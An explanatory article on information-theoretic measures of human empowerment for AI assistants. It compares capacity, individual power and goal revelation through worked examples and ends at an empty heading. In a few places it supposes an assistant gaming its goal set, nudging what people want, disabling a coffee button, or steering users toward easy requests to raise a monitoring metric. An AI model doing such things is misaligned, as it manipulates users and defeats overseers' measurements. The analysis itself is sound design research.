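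This version also counts states that the person passes through without making any decision. Suppose a moving walkway carries someone through seven positions whatever they do. Including the starting point, that makes eight goals reached with certainty, which score 3 bits without discounting. A person who can choose freely among seven final outcomes also scores log₂(1 + 7) = 3 bits. Discounting with $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 2$ helps, because it lowers the walkway's score to 2.10 bits and that of the free choice among seven only to 2.74. But the walkway still scores more than a free choice between two outcomes (1.39 bits).

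Heitzig and Potham use the same recursion when several paths lead to one state. Each goal is then a possible continuation of the trajectory instead of a place. On the open floor of the earlier grid, an agent with two steps can reach 13 cells but can follow 31 different continuations of up to two steps, including staying at the start. Walking north and then east counts as a different goal from walking east and then north. Some people care about the route, but usually the difference matters little, as with the red and blue cars.

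### Weighting goals by how likely they are

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle way between ignoring a person's actual goals and trying to infer them. The assistant would start out ignorant of the person's goals and update its beliefs as it watches them, as in an assistance game. It would replace the plain sum over goals with an expected value, using a probability $p(g)$ for each goal:

$$I_p(s) = \log_2 \sum_g p(g)\, C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

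If all $N$ goals are equally likely, this equals individual power minus $\log_2 N$, so with a fixed goal set the assistant ranks situations for that person as before.

The weights solve part of the splitting problem. If tea has a probability of 0.5, each of its ten deadlines gets 0.05, and the total is the same as with one goal. Splitting tea by the ten positions of the cup's handle still lowers the sum, from 1 to 0.505 even on the faultless machine, because the person has only a 10% chance of getting each position. The assistant must also learn that hardly anyone cares where the handle points.

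How quickly the assistant learns a person's goal affects whether it keeps their options open or helps with the most likely goal. Suppose a person may be going to the kitchen or the garden. The assistant can leave both routes as they are, with a capability of 0.8 for each, or rearrange the furniture to guarantee access to the kitchen but make the garden unreachable. With $\zeta = 2$, leaving both routes open scores 0.64 inside the logarithm, and rearranging scores the probability the assistant assigns to the person wanting the kitchen. If that probability is 0.5, the assistant keeps both routes open. If the person turns left and the assistant raises it to 0.8, the assistant closes off the garden. A slower learner that raised it only to 0.6 would still keep both open. Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting the rates of learning and unlearning to get anything between a purely empowering agent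 and a pure assistant.

This brings back the risks of goal inference, since a goal with a probability of zero gets no protection. A changing prior can also give the assistant a reason to influence what people want. Suppose the capability is 1 for tea and 0.5 for coffee. With equal probabilities, the sum is 0.625. If the assistant got the person into the habit of drinking tea, and its probability for tea rose to 0.9, the sum would rise to 0.925 even though the machine hadn't improved. The plain sum doesn't reward this. A partial remedy is for the assistant to judge future situations by the probabilities it holds now, so that it gains nothing from changing them.

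### Control over the list

An assistant might also increase measured power by changing the goal set. On the drinks machine with 90% reliability, a perfect repair raises individual power by 0.30 bits. Replacing the goal of getting tea with the ten deadlines raises it by 2.46 bits, about eight times as much, and requires no work on the machine. In Heitzig and Potham's formal model the assistant cannot do this, because the goal set is fixed before it chooses any actions. In a deployed system, the choice of goals may be less separate from the choice of actions. If the same training process shapes both the assistant's decisions and its model of human goals, it could favour a goal set on which the assistant appears to do well.

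Heitzig and Potham worry about "convenient" goal sets and world models of this kind, and they list the choice of goals and the model's level of detail among what independent critics should attack. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say outright that a robot that maximises a capability-based objective "can game that choice" of goals. They leave the analysis, and what they call an architectural repair, to a companion manuscript.

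Keeping the goal set outside the assistant's control would stop the assistant from changing it, but not from exploiting a badly chosen one. The assistant that disconnected the coffee button left the goals unchanged and maximised a sum in which tea appeared ten times. Designers could look for such cases by computing the assistant's preferred action under several reasonable goal sets and checking whether it changes. For the machine that breaks down half the time, merging the ten deadlines into one goal reverses the decision.

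## Does higher channel capacity mean that a person can attain more goals?

Higher channel capacity does not always let a person attain more goals, although a person with almost no capacity cannot reliably attain many different ones. Heitzig and Potham proved an inequality between capacity and individual power for a single choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected the two measures over several steps and constructed cases in which a person has high capacity but cannot attain any goal.

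### A single choice

Heitzig and Potham's inequality applies to a person who acts once, knows what each action does and makes no mistakes. Every possible outcome counts as one goal, so the person's capability for an outcome $o$ is its probability under the action that suits it best. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discounting, individual power is then at least the capacity:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_o \max_a p(o \mid a) \;\ge\; \mathcal{E}(s).$$

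For the drinks machine with 90% reliability, individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.848 bits and the capacity is 0.531 bits.

To prove the inequality, we call the sum inside the logarithm $Z$ (1.8 here). Dividing each term of the sum by $Z$ gives a reference distribution $q(o)$ over outcomes, here 1/2 for each drink. No action makes an outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as it is under $q$, so the logarithm of the ratio $p(o \mid a)/q(o)$ never exceeds $\log_2 Z$. Mutual information is at most the average of this logarithm, however often the person uses each action, so capacity cannot exceed $\log_2 Z$.

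For the drinks machine, this logarithm is 0.848 when the right drink arrives and −2.322 when the wrong one does. Individual power equals the first value, and capacity is the weighted average of the two.

Researchers in computer security had already studied the same formula. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, considered an eavesdropper who sees something related to a secret, such as the timing of someone's keystrokes. They defined "maximal leakage" as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can raise the eavesdropper's chance of guessing any secret that depends on the input. If a person presses the two buttons equally often, seeing the drink raises an eavesdropper's chance of guessing the button from 50% to 90%, which is a factor of 1.8, or 0.848 bits.

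Issa and colleagues proved that maximal leakage is never below the channel capacity when every input is used, which independently supports Heitzig and Potham's inequality. They also showed that leakage can exceed mutual information by any factor. If the drinks machine were right only 51% of the time, individual power would be about 0.029 bits and capacity about 0.0003 bits, roughly a hundred times less. Issa and colleagues explain that capacity reflects only what a receiver could reconstruct reliably, whereas leakage includes any advantage in guessing. A person who wants tea is still slightly better off pressing the tea button on a machine with 51% reliability, even though the machine is nearly useless for sending messages.

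The inequality sets a minimum for individual power. It doesn't imply that power rises whenever capacity does, as a comparison of several machines shows.

| Machine | Capability for each drink | Capacity | Power, $\zeta = 1$ | Power, $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons 90% reliable | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.848 | 0.696 |
| Tea button perfect, coffee button 80% reliable | 1, 0.8 | 0.618 | 0.848 | 0.714 |
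| Three buttons, each excluding one of three drinks | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.585 | −0.415 |
| Both buttons 60% reliable | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.263 | −0.474 |

In the third row, one button serves tea or coffee at random, another coffee or cocoa, and the last cocoa or tea. An assistant that maximised capacity would replace the first machine with this one, because its capacity is 0.585 rather than 0.531. The person could then rule out the drink they disliked most, but they would get the drink they wanted only half the time instead of 90% of the time. The replacement therefore has higher capacity but gives the person less individual power, even though they make no mistakes and every outcome is a goal.

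When $\zeta$ is above 1, individual power can be lower than capacity, as in the last two rows. Heitzig and Potham prove that it is still at least

$$\max_{p(a)} \big[ I(A;O) - (\zeta - 1)\, H(O \mid A) \big],$$

where $H(O \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. This is a version of capacity with a penalty for unreliable actions. For the first machine with $\zeta = 2$, it is 0.531 − 0.469 = 0.062 bits, well below the individual power of 0.696. For the third machine it is 0.585 − 1 = −0.415 bits, exactly the individual power.

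The other conditions also matter. If someone presses the wrong button 30% of the time, they get the drink they want in 66% of cases. Their individual power with $\zeta = 1$ falls to log₂ 1.32 ≈ 0.40 bits, below the machine's capacity, which is still 0.531 bits. The inequality can also fail if some outcome isn't a goal. The machine that shows an error light instead of serving the wrong drink has a capacity of 0.9 bits, but if tea and coffee are the only goals, the person's power is 0.848 bits. Counting the error light as a third goal raises it to log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.926 bits and restores the inequality, although hardly anyone would want to see the error light.

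Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold over many steps for a suitable choice of goal set, but they have not proved it.

### How much a trajectory reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate the two measures through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal $G$ and the trajectory $\tau$ that results from pursuing it:

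$$I(G;\tau \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \tau, s).$$

Suppose an observer considers $N$ goals equally likely, so their uncertainty about the person's goal is $\log_2 N$ bits. These probabilities are the observer's, not the assistant's. Goal revelation is the average amount by which watching the person reduces the observer's uncertainty. It is zero if the person would act the same way whatever they wanted.

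A trajectory might not reveal the whole goal for two reasons. A person who wants tea to drink and a person who wants tea for a guest may press the same button, so nothing they do at the machine distinguishes their goals. Two people may also press different buttons but receive the same drink because the machine is faulty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the first problem aliasing and the second ambiguity. The uncertainty about the goal that remains after watching is exactly the sum of the two. Repairing the machine would reduce ambiguity but not aliasing.

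Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\tau \mid s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \tau \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_h(s).$$

The rightmost term is the person's closed-loop capacity. To its left is the directed information from the actions they actually take to the trajectory, followed by goal revelation. $B(s)$ is a lower bound on goal revelation, calculated from individual power, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call a floor.

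The right-hand inequality holds because capacity is a maximum over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. The middle one holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Directed information can be larger than goal revelation if those actions also vary for reasons unrelated to the goal:

$$I(A_h \to \tau \mid s) = I(G;\tau \mid s) + I(A_h \to \tau \mid G, s).$$

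The last term is zero for anyone whose goal and observations completely determine what they do. On the windy bridge, for example, a person who leans correctly and then opens whichever of sixteen doors they want reveals 4 bits about their goal, and their directed information is also 4 bits. The capacity is 4.25 bits because it includes deliberate falls.

Ordinary mutual information would need a different argument, because people respond to outcomes as well as affecting them. The usual rule, that outcomes cannot reveal more about a goal than actions do, assumes that influence runs only from goal to actions to outcomes. For example, someone might hope for rain or sunshine and cheer if they get it. The weather alone reveals nothing about their hopes, but an observer who hears the cheer and also sees the rain learns that the person wanted rain, even though the person did not cause it.

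### From individual power to the floor

The argument for the left-hand inequality has five steps and uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain someone can remain if they usually guess correctly.

1. An observer watches the trajectory and guesses whichever goal it fulfilled. If it fulfilled none, the observer makes a fixed default guess.
2. The guess is right whenever the person attains the goal they were pursuing. If that goal is $g$, the observer is therefore right with a probability of at least $C(s,g)$. Discounting can only make $C(s,g)$ smaller.
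3. Averaging over $N$ equally likely goals gives

$$p(\text{right}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_g C(s,g) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta} = \frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}.$$

The second inequality holds because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power $\zeta \ge 1$ cannot increase it.

4. The observer's error rate is therefore at most $e = 1 - 2^{I(s)}/N$. To remove the remaining uncertainty, they would have to learn whether the guess was wrong, which takes at most $h(e)$ bits. If it was wrong, they would also have to learn which of the other $N-1$ goals was the right one.
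5. Subtracting these amounts from the initial uncertainty gives

$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2 (N-1).$$

If individual power is zero or negative, the bound on errors is no better than random guessing, and the floor $B(s)$ is zero. When individual power is positive, $B(s)$ rises with it and reaches $\log_2 N$ when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

For the drinks machine, $N = 2$ and individual power with $\zeta = 1$ is 0.848 bits, so $e = 0.1$ and $B(s) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. Goal revelation, directed information and capacity are also 0.531 bits. With $\zeta = 2$, the error bound $e$ rises to 0.19 and the floor $B(s)$ drops to 0.299 bits, although the machine and the person are the same.

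This example also shows why the theorem is consistent with the earlier inequality. Individual power (0.848 bits) is above the capacity, but the floor calculated from it (0.531 bits) is not. The theorem's lower bound on capacity is this floor, $B(s)$, rather than individual power itself. Both results apply to a single choice in which every outcome is a goal, the person makes no mistakes and $\zeta = 1$, so capacity in that case lies between $B(s)$ and $I(s)$.

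The theorem also limits what a person with low capacity can attain. With four goals, their average capability is at most about 0.81 if their capacity is 1 bit, and at most 0.25, the level of chance, if it is zero. These limits hold only if no trajectory fulfils two goals, a condition the observer in the first step also needs. If the goals were the ten deadlines for tea, a machine with one working button would have zero capacity and still let the person attain all ten.

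To keep goals separate, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues usually count only the first target a person reaches, so someone who passes through the kitchen on the way to the garden does not count as having attained the garden. They also assume that no goal is fulfilled at the start, which is why they drop the coverage condition. The theorem covers a fixed number of steps, during which the person's goal doesn't change. The person, the assistant and the observer must all see the complete state, so the result does not cover a person who cannot tell which way the machine is wired today. When the capabilities come from a behaviour model, the floor applies to a real person only as far as the model is accurate.

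The paper is a preprint. It reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code. One author directed this work and revised the prose, and other instances of Claude, together with Google's Gemini, looked for mistakes. The authors take full responsibility for the result. The argument for the floor is short and uses well-known inequalities, so a reader can check it by hand, but review by mathematicians outside the project would still be valuable. Independent comparisons of the rival measures would also be valuable, because Jobst Heitzig is an author of both this paper and the definition of individual power.

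### Influence over things nobody wants

Capacity can be high even when goal revelation is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to act. The hall also has a board of seven switches. One assistant policy makes the board respond to the person but keeps the rooms closed, while the other opens the rooms and freezes the board.

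With the board working, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step. These eight choices give 8³ = 512 trajectories over three steps, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait in the hall throughout. That makes 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits.

| | Board works, rooms closed | Rooms open, board frozen |
|---|---|---|
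| Capacity, counting whole trajectories | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Capacity, counting only the final state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability for each room | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that maximised the person's capacity would keep the rooms closed. The 2005 definition, which uses only the last sensor reading, leads to the same choice (second row), because in three steps the person can produce 64 patterns on the board but reach only five final positions when the rooms are open. Even two switches would be enough, since they give 3³ = 27 trajectories, or 4.75 bits. The advantage of the board grows without limit as one adds switches or steps.

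The person could use the board to signal which room they wanted, but that would not open the door. The signal could also reveal at most 2 bits about their goal, because there are only four possible goals.

This example depends on leaving the board's patterns out of the goal set. If each final state counted as a goal, individual power would also be higher with the board working, at 6 bits against 2.32. That would be reasonable if the switches were letters on a keyboard and the person wanted to write. The example therefore shows what goes wrong when an assistant gives the person influence over things they would never want to change, but not how to identify those things. Using individual power avoids the error only if someone has chosen the goals well.

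### The right amount of influence with the wrong results

Goal revelation does not guarantee that people attain their goals either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a device like the drinks machine with an error light. The trajectory identifies the goal in the 90% of cases where the device works and reveals nothing about it in the other 10%, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose someone swaps the two outcomes and the person keeps pressing the same button for each goal. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the person's goal from the outcome. But the person's capability falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals, and the floor falls from 0.531 to 0 bits. No measure that stays the same when goals swap outcomes can guarantee any minimum capability.

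The swap changes individual power here because the person doesn't adapt. If they learned of the swap, they would press the other button and both capabilities would return to 0.9. Swapping the wires doesn't change individual power for the perfectly informed person in Heitzig and Potham's inequality. The harm from relabelled controls therefore depends on what the person knows and how easily they can adjust.

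Interface designers had already met this problem. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train interfaces for people who control a computer or robot through unusual signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures, without asking them what they were trying to do. They observed that scrambling the keys on a keyboard would make typing much harder but would not change the information that a key press carries about the next letter on the screen, because each key would still produce one letter.

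Their solution adds a second term. If $X$ is the user's command, $S$ the present state and $S'$ the next one, the score is

$$I(S;X) + I(X;S' \mid S) = I\big(X;(S,S')\big).$$

The first term on the left measures how well the situation predicts the user's command, and the second is the user's influence on the next state. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, so they expect the first term to be higher for an intuitive interface.

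The researchers tested the score on existing data covering more than 540,000 time steps, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled simulated robot arms and played Lunar Lander. It predicted how well people did in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In one set of Lunar Lander games, the correlation was strongly negative. To prevent crashes, a copilot often ignored the player's commands, which reduced the player's immediate influence but gave them more influence later. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured influence on the end of the game instead of the next moment. They made this change after seeing the negative result, and acknowledge that choosing the right time to measure influence requires knowing when the user wants a command to take effect.

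Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to steer a cursor with a mouse whose direction the program rotated by an unknown angle. The program tried up to 30 angles for each person and searched for those with a high score. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance, and participants reached their targets faster than with random angles. But the program tended to settle on either an ordinary mouse or one that moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction.

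The reversed mouse is a relabelling, like the swapped outcomes, and the added term did not reliably rule it out. But participants could compensate. One described doing the opposite of what they normally did, and two said angles near 90 degrees were the hardest. An assistant that assumed people always pushed the mouse towards their target would wrongly conclude that the reversed mouse left them powerless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present goal-attainment capability as an alternative that needs no assumption about erratic commands, but it does need a behaviour model that predicts whether people will adapt.

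### Agreement in randomly generated situations

The board and the swapped controls are designed to make the measures disagree, so they don't show how often the measures disagree elsewhere. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose once among eight actions. Each action could lead to five outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a goal, $\zeta$ was 1, and the person always chose the best action for their goal.

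The four quantities were in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, about twice the capacity. Most of the uncertainty about the person's goal remained after the outcome was known. Of this, 1.687 bits remained because different actions could have the same result, and 0.138 bits because two or more goals sometimes had the same best action.

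The next table compares how the measures ranked the 50 states in each environment. The floor rises with individual power, so the two rank the states identically. The third column, derived from the rank correlation, gives the chance that two measures agree about which of two randomly chosen states is better.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Agreement on a random pair | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
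| Capacity and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and individual power | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Capacity and individual power | 0.581 | 79% | – |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip. The comparison is a little misleading, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would put the same state first only 2% of the time. Disagreements about the best state were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest individual power was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for capacity.

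In these environments, raising capacity would usually raise individual power too. But the simulation leaves out both problems described above, because every outcome is a goal and no controls are swapped. Adding irrelevant switches or relabelling the outcomes could remove the agreement entirely. Agreement also fell as the number of outcomes and actions grew, and real situations have far more of both. In a smaller set of runs, the rank correlation between capacity and goal revelation was 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

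### A measurement from interaction logs

The floor $B(s)$ depends on people's capabilities for goals they may never have pursued, so nobody can calculate it from a record of what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second floor that a company or regulator could estimate from the logs of a deployed system. It also allows goals to overlap.

The calculation divides each log into separate interactions and uses two averages. One is the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, $\bar{P}$. The other is the number of goals that an interaction fulfils, intended or not, $\bar{K}$. If there are $N$ possible goals, a goal picked at random would be fulfilled with probability $q = \bar{K}/N$. Goal revelation is then at least

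$$\bar{P} \log_2 \frac{\bar{P}}{q} + (1 - \bar{P}) \log_2 \frac{1 - \bar{P}}{1 - q},$$

which measures how far the actual success rate is from the rate expected by chance.

Suppose a system's users have ten possible goals and each interaction fulfils two of them on average, so the chance rate is 20%. If people attain the goal they are pursuing 80% of the time, the floor is 1.2 bits. It falls to 0.32 bits at a 50% success rate and to zero at 20%. But if people never attain their goal while interactions still fulfil two others, the floor is also 0.32 bits, because consistent failure reveals something about what a person wanted too. Anyone using the floor as a warning sign would therefore have to check whether the success rate is above or below chance.

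Estimating the figure also requires knowing which goal the person was pursuing in each interaction. A company could ask its users, but measures of human power were supposed to make such information unnecessary. With those answers, the company could also track the success rate directly. Unlike the success rate, the floor corrects for easy successes. For example, if interactions fulfil nine of the ten goals whatever people do, a success rate of 90% gives a floor of zero.

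Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the figure for monitoring and advise against training a system to increase it, because doing so would make the figure unreliable. An assistant trained this way could steer people towards requests that are easy to fulfil and easy to tell apart.

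## How do the measures treat people who err, follow habits or misjudge others?

Capacity measures the best use anyone could make of the available actions, while individual power measures what a particular person would achieve if they pursued each goal. An assistant that relies on the second measure therefore needs a model of the mistakes people make.

### A model of what people do

Heitzig and Potham allow any human behaviour model, but they suggest one that mixes habit with imperfect deliberation. For a person with goal $g$ in state $s$, the probability of action $a$ is

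$$p(a \mid s,g) = \nu\, p_0(a \mid s,g) + (1-\nu)\, \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,g,a')}}.$$

With probability $\nu$ the person acts out of habit, as described by $p_0$. Otherwise they use Boltzmann choice, the same soft maximisation that Myers and colleagues assumed in their theorem. $Q$ is the person's own estimate of their chance of reaching the goal after each action, and $\beta$ is their rationality. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always taking the action they think best.

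The estimate $Q$ depends on what the person believes about other people, and those beliefs may be wrong. The assistant uses the person's beliefs to predict what they will do, but its own model of the world to predict what will happen. Suppose someone wants to reach a meeting on time. They think the lift will have room 90% of the time, but colleagues fill it so often that it has room only 30% of the time. They know the stairs would get them there on time in 60% of cases. The table gives their capability for arriving on time, without discounting.

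| How the person chooses | Mistaken about the lift | Correct about the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes what they think is best | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 3$ | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| The same, but takes the lift from habit half the time | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the only outcomes are arriving on time and arriving late, the capacity is about 0.067 bits in every case. A capacity maximiser would therefore gain nothing by telling the person how full the lift is. An assistant maximising individual power would gain from telling them, though less if the person usually takes the lift without thinking.

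Social norms enter the model through habits and beliefs about others. In a country where people drive on the right, a driver keeps right partly from habit and partly because they expect others to do so. Heitzig and Potham say that habits, beliefs about others and the balance between habit and deliberation are the only parts of the world model that depend significantly on meaning. They expect systems built on language models to supply this knowledge, because such systems already understand social norms.

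In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that the person expects the worst action the assistant has not ruled out. They say they chose this assumption to encourage the assistant to make commitments, not because it is realistic. It may therefore predict people's behaviour badly, and the assistant uses the same predictions to estimate how much power people have.

The model may give more than one prediction. A person's estimate of what an action is worth depends on how well they expect to choose later. If states can recur, pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because someone who expects to choose badly later has less reason to choose carefully now. Heitzig and Potham describe a case with two states in which the equations can have three solutions, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic. The 2026 version avoids the problem by assuming that no state recurs.

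### How many options to offer

Suppose an assistant decides how many options to put on a menu. Each option leads with certainty to a different outcome, and each outcome is one possible goal. The person has no relevant habits and knows what each option does, so the right option has an estimated value of 1 and the others 0. With $k$ options, they pick the right one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$. Ignoring the discount for the single step, which would lower every menu's score equally, individual power is

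$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}.$$

The first term rises as the menu grows, but the second falls because there are more wrong options to pick by mistake. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best size:

$$k^* \approx \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 3$, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options.

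| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Capacity | Individual power | Goal revelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.00 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 9 | 72% | 3.17 bits | 2.20 bits | 1.45 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits | 1.28 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 364 | 5% | 8.51 bits | 0.00 bits | 0.15 bits |

An agent that maximises capacity would offer as many options as it could, but a menu of 364 options gives a person no more individual power than a menu of one.

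Measuring the influence of a person's actual choices would not correct this. If someone picks at random from 100 options, their choices still determine the outcome, so their effective empowerment is 6.64 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count none of this influence as goal revelation. The last column assumes the person is equally likely to want each option.

The same column also gives the capacity of a different channel, from the option a person wants to the option they pick. A designer could therefore treat slips as noise in this channel, in which case a capacity maximiser would offer nine options. But capacity would still not measure whether people get what they want, as in the example of the drinks machine with swapped wires.

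At the menu size that maximizes individual power, the person's chance of getting what they want is only a little above $1 - 1/\zeta$, unless $\beta$ is small. With $\zeta = 2$, they get the wrong thing nearly half the time. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 shortens the menu to about 10 options and raises their chance of success to 69%, while lowering $\zeta$ to 1.1 lengthens the menu to about 190 options.

### Do people choose worse from longer menus?

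Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the harm from having too many options. Studies of it usually measure people's motivation to choose and their satisfaction afterwards. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, but results varied considerably, with strong overload in some studies and benefits from more options in others.

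Zhang and Xu note that findings on whether having many options harms people are widely seen as inconsistent, even across meta-analyses. The effect seems to depend on how complex the options are, how difficult the decision is and how sure people are about what they want.

The Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety*, a summary of a 2025 meta-analysis, reports that each added option increases perceived variety less as the range grows. People easily notice an increase from five options to ten, but not one from 150 to 160. Capacity behaves similarly, since the first increase adds 1 bit and the second about 0.09. However, perceiving more variety is different from being able to find the right option.

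These results don't directly test the menu formula, which concerns how often people get what they want, but they suggest that the number of options alone is a poor guide to how difficult a choice is. The formula treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, so it predicts that someone looking for tea on a list of 100 drinks will find it only 17% of the time, even if the list is alphabetical.

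Under the same behaviour model, an assistant could help without removing any options. Suppose it sorts the 100 options into ten groups of ten, and the person chooses a group and then an option. If they choose the right group, they then pick the right option 69% of the time. At the first step, the right group is worth 0.69 to them and the others nothing, so they choose it 47% of the time. Their overall chance of success rises from 17% to 32%. Their individual power without discounting rises from 1.51 to 3.39 bits, which is more than the best single list, with 19 options, provides. The result about menu size therefore applies only when an assistant must present all the options at once.

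### Asking before acting

An assistant can also protect people from slips by asking them to confirm an order. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, and each time they speak they name the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$. The assistant decides in advance that the person must state their choice $n$ times. If all $n$ statements agree, it acts; otherwise they start again. Each statement takes one step, so the capability for either goal is

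$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^n (1-\varepsilon)^n}{1 - \gamma_h^n\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n - \varepsilon^n\right)}.$$

The numerator covers getting the right result in the first round. The bracketed expression in the denominator is the probability that the statements disagree and the person has to start again. The table uses an error rate of 10%, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\zeta = 2$.

| Requests for confirmation | Assistant finally does the wrong thing | Average steps | Capability for each goal | Individual power |
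|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 3 | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

One request is best. A second would prevent most of the remaining mistakes, but the loss from the delay would slightly outweigh the gain. These figures assume the assistant considers only the person's power at the moment they start to give the order. If it also valued their later power, it would have another reason to wait, because the person can still decide until the assistant acts.

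The best number of requests first rises and then falls as people make more mistakes. The assistant should obey at once if people err 1% of the time, ask twice if they err 20% to 40% of the time, and obey at once again if they err 49% of the time, because an almost random reply is hardly worth waiting for.

According to Heitzig and Potham, a capacity maximiser would have no reason to ask questions, since it does not consider human mistakes, and with discounting it would obey immediately. This is true if capacity counts only the assistant's final action, but the closed-loop version counts whole trajectories. Suppose the state records what the person has said. If the assistant obeys the first order, the person can produce two histories over three steps, or 1 bit. If it asks twice, the person can produce eight, or 3 bits. The assistant would then ask more questions to give the person more ways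 of answering, even if the person never made a mistake.

Confirmation helps in this example because each slip is independent of the last. If a person has misread the labels and thinks A is B, they will confirm the wrong order every time. Asking once would then lower their capability from 0.891 to 0.882, because it adds a delay without catching the mistake.

### Errors that are not random

People often make the same mistake repeatedly, and Boltzmann choice represents this badly. It can only make people less reliable at choosing the action that looks best to them, so a person who understands their options always has at least an even chance of choosing the better of two. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also points out that someone would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly to choose in exactly the Boltzmann proportions. The model therefore describes a person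 who calculates without error but chooses imperfectly. Heitzig and Potham's version allows for mistaken beliefs, but still assumes that people work out the consequences of those beliefs correctly.

Suppose a cooker has two rings and two knobs, laid out so confusingly that people turn the wrong knob 75% of the time. Their capability for heating either ring is 0.25, which gives −3 bits of individual power with $\zeta = 2$. Swapping the connections would raise the capabilities to 0.75 and their power to 0.17 bits, if people kept turning the same knobs. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann model and assumes that people know what each knob does will calculate no benefit from the swap. To detect the benefit, it needs to know about this habit and include it in $p_0$.

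Evidence of how much this matters comes from reward learning, where a program tries to infer what people value from their choices. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model on the responses. They usually assume Boltzmann choice with one fixed $\beta$ for all judgements. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this assumption on questions designed to trigger known biases. They simulated people who preferred the biased answer to the correct one in three of every four comparisons.

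A language model trained with a fixed $\beta$ then gave the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. The result was similar for every fixed value they tried. The formula explains why. If people prefer the biased answer three to one, the reward model fits them best when

$$r(\text{biased}) - r(\text{correct}) = \frac{\ln 3}{\beta}.$$

Changing $\beta$ changes the size of this difference, but for any positive value the biased answer still gets the higher reward.

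Horter and colleagues therefore gave each judgement its own $\beta$. Another language model estimated how likely the chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and judgements it rated as probably biased got a low $\beta$, so they had little influence on training. This raised the share of correct answers to 67.6%. The improvement depended on how well that model detected the bias. The gain over a fixed $\beta$ was above 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

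This experiment used artificial biased judgements, so it does not show how often real people's errors would mislead a reward model. The method also solves an easier problem than an empowering assistant faces. A reward model can give little weight to judgements that look biased, but an assistant that measures capability has to predict what the biased person will do.

### When the assistant underrates people

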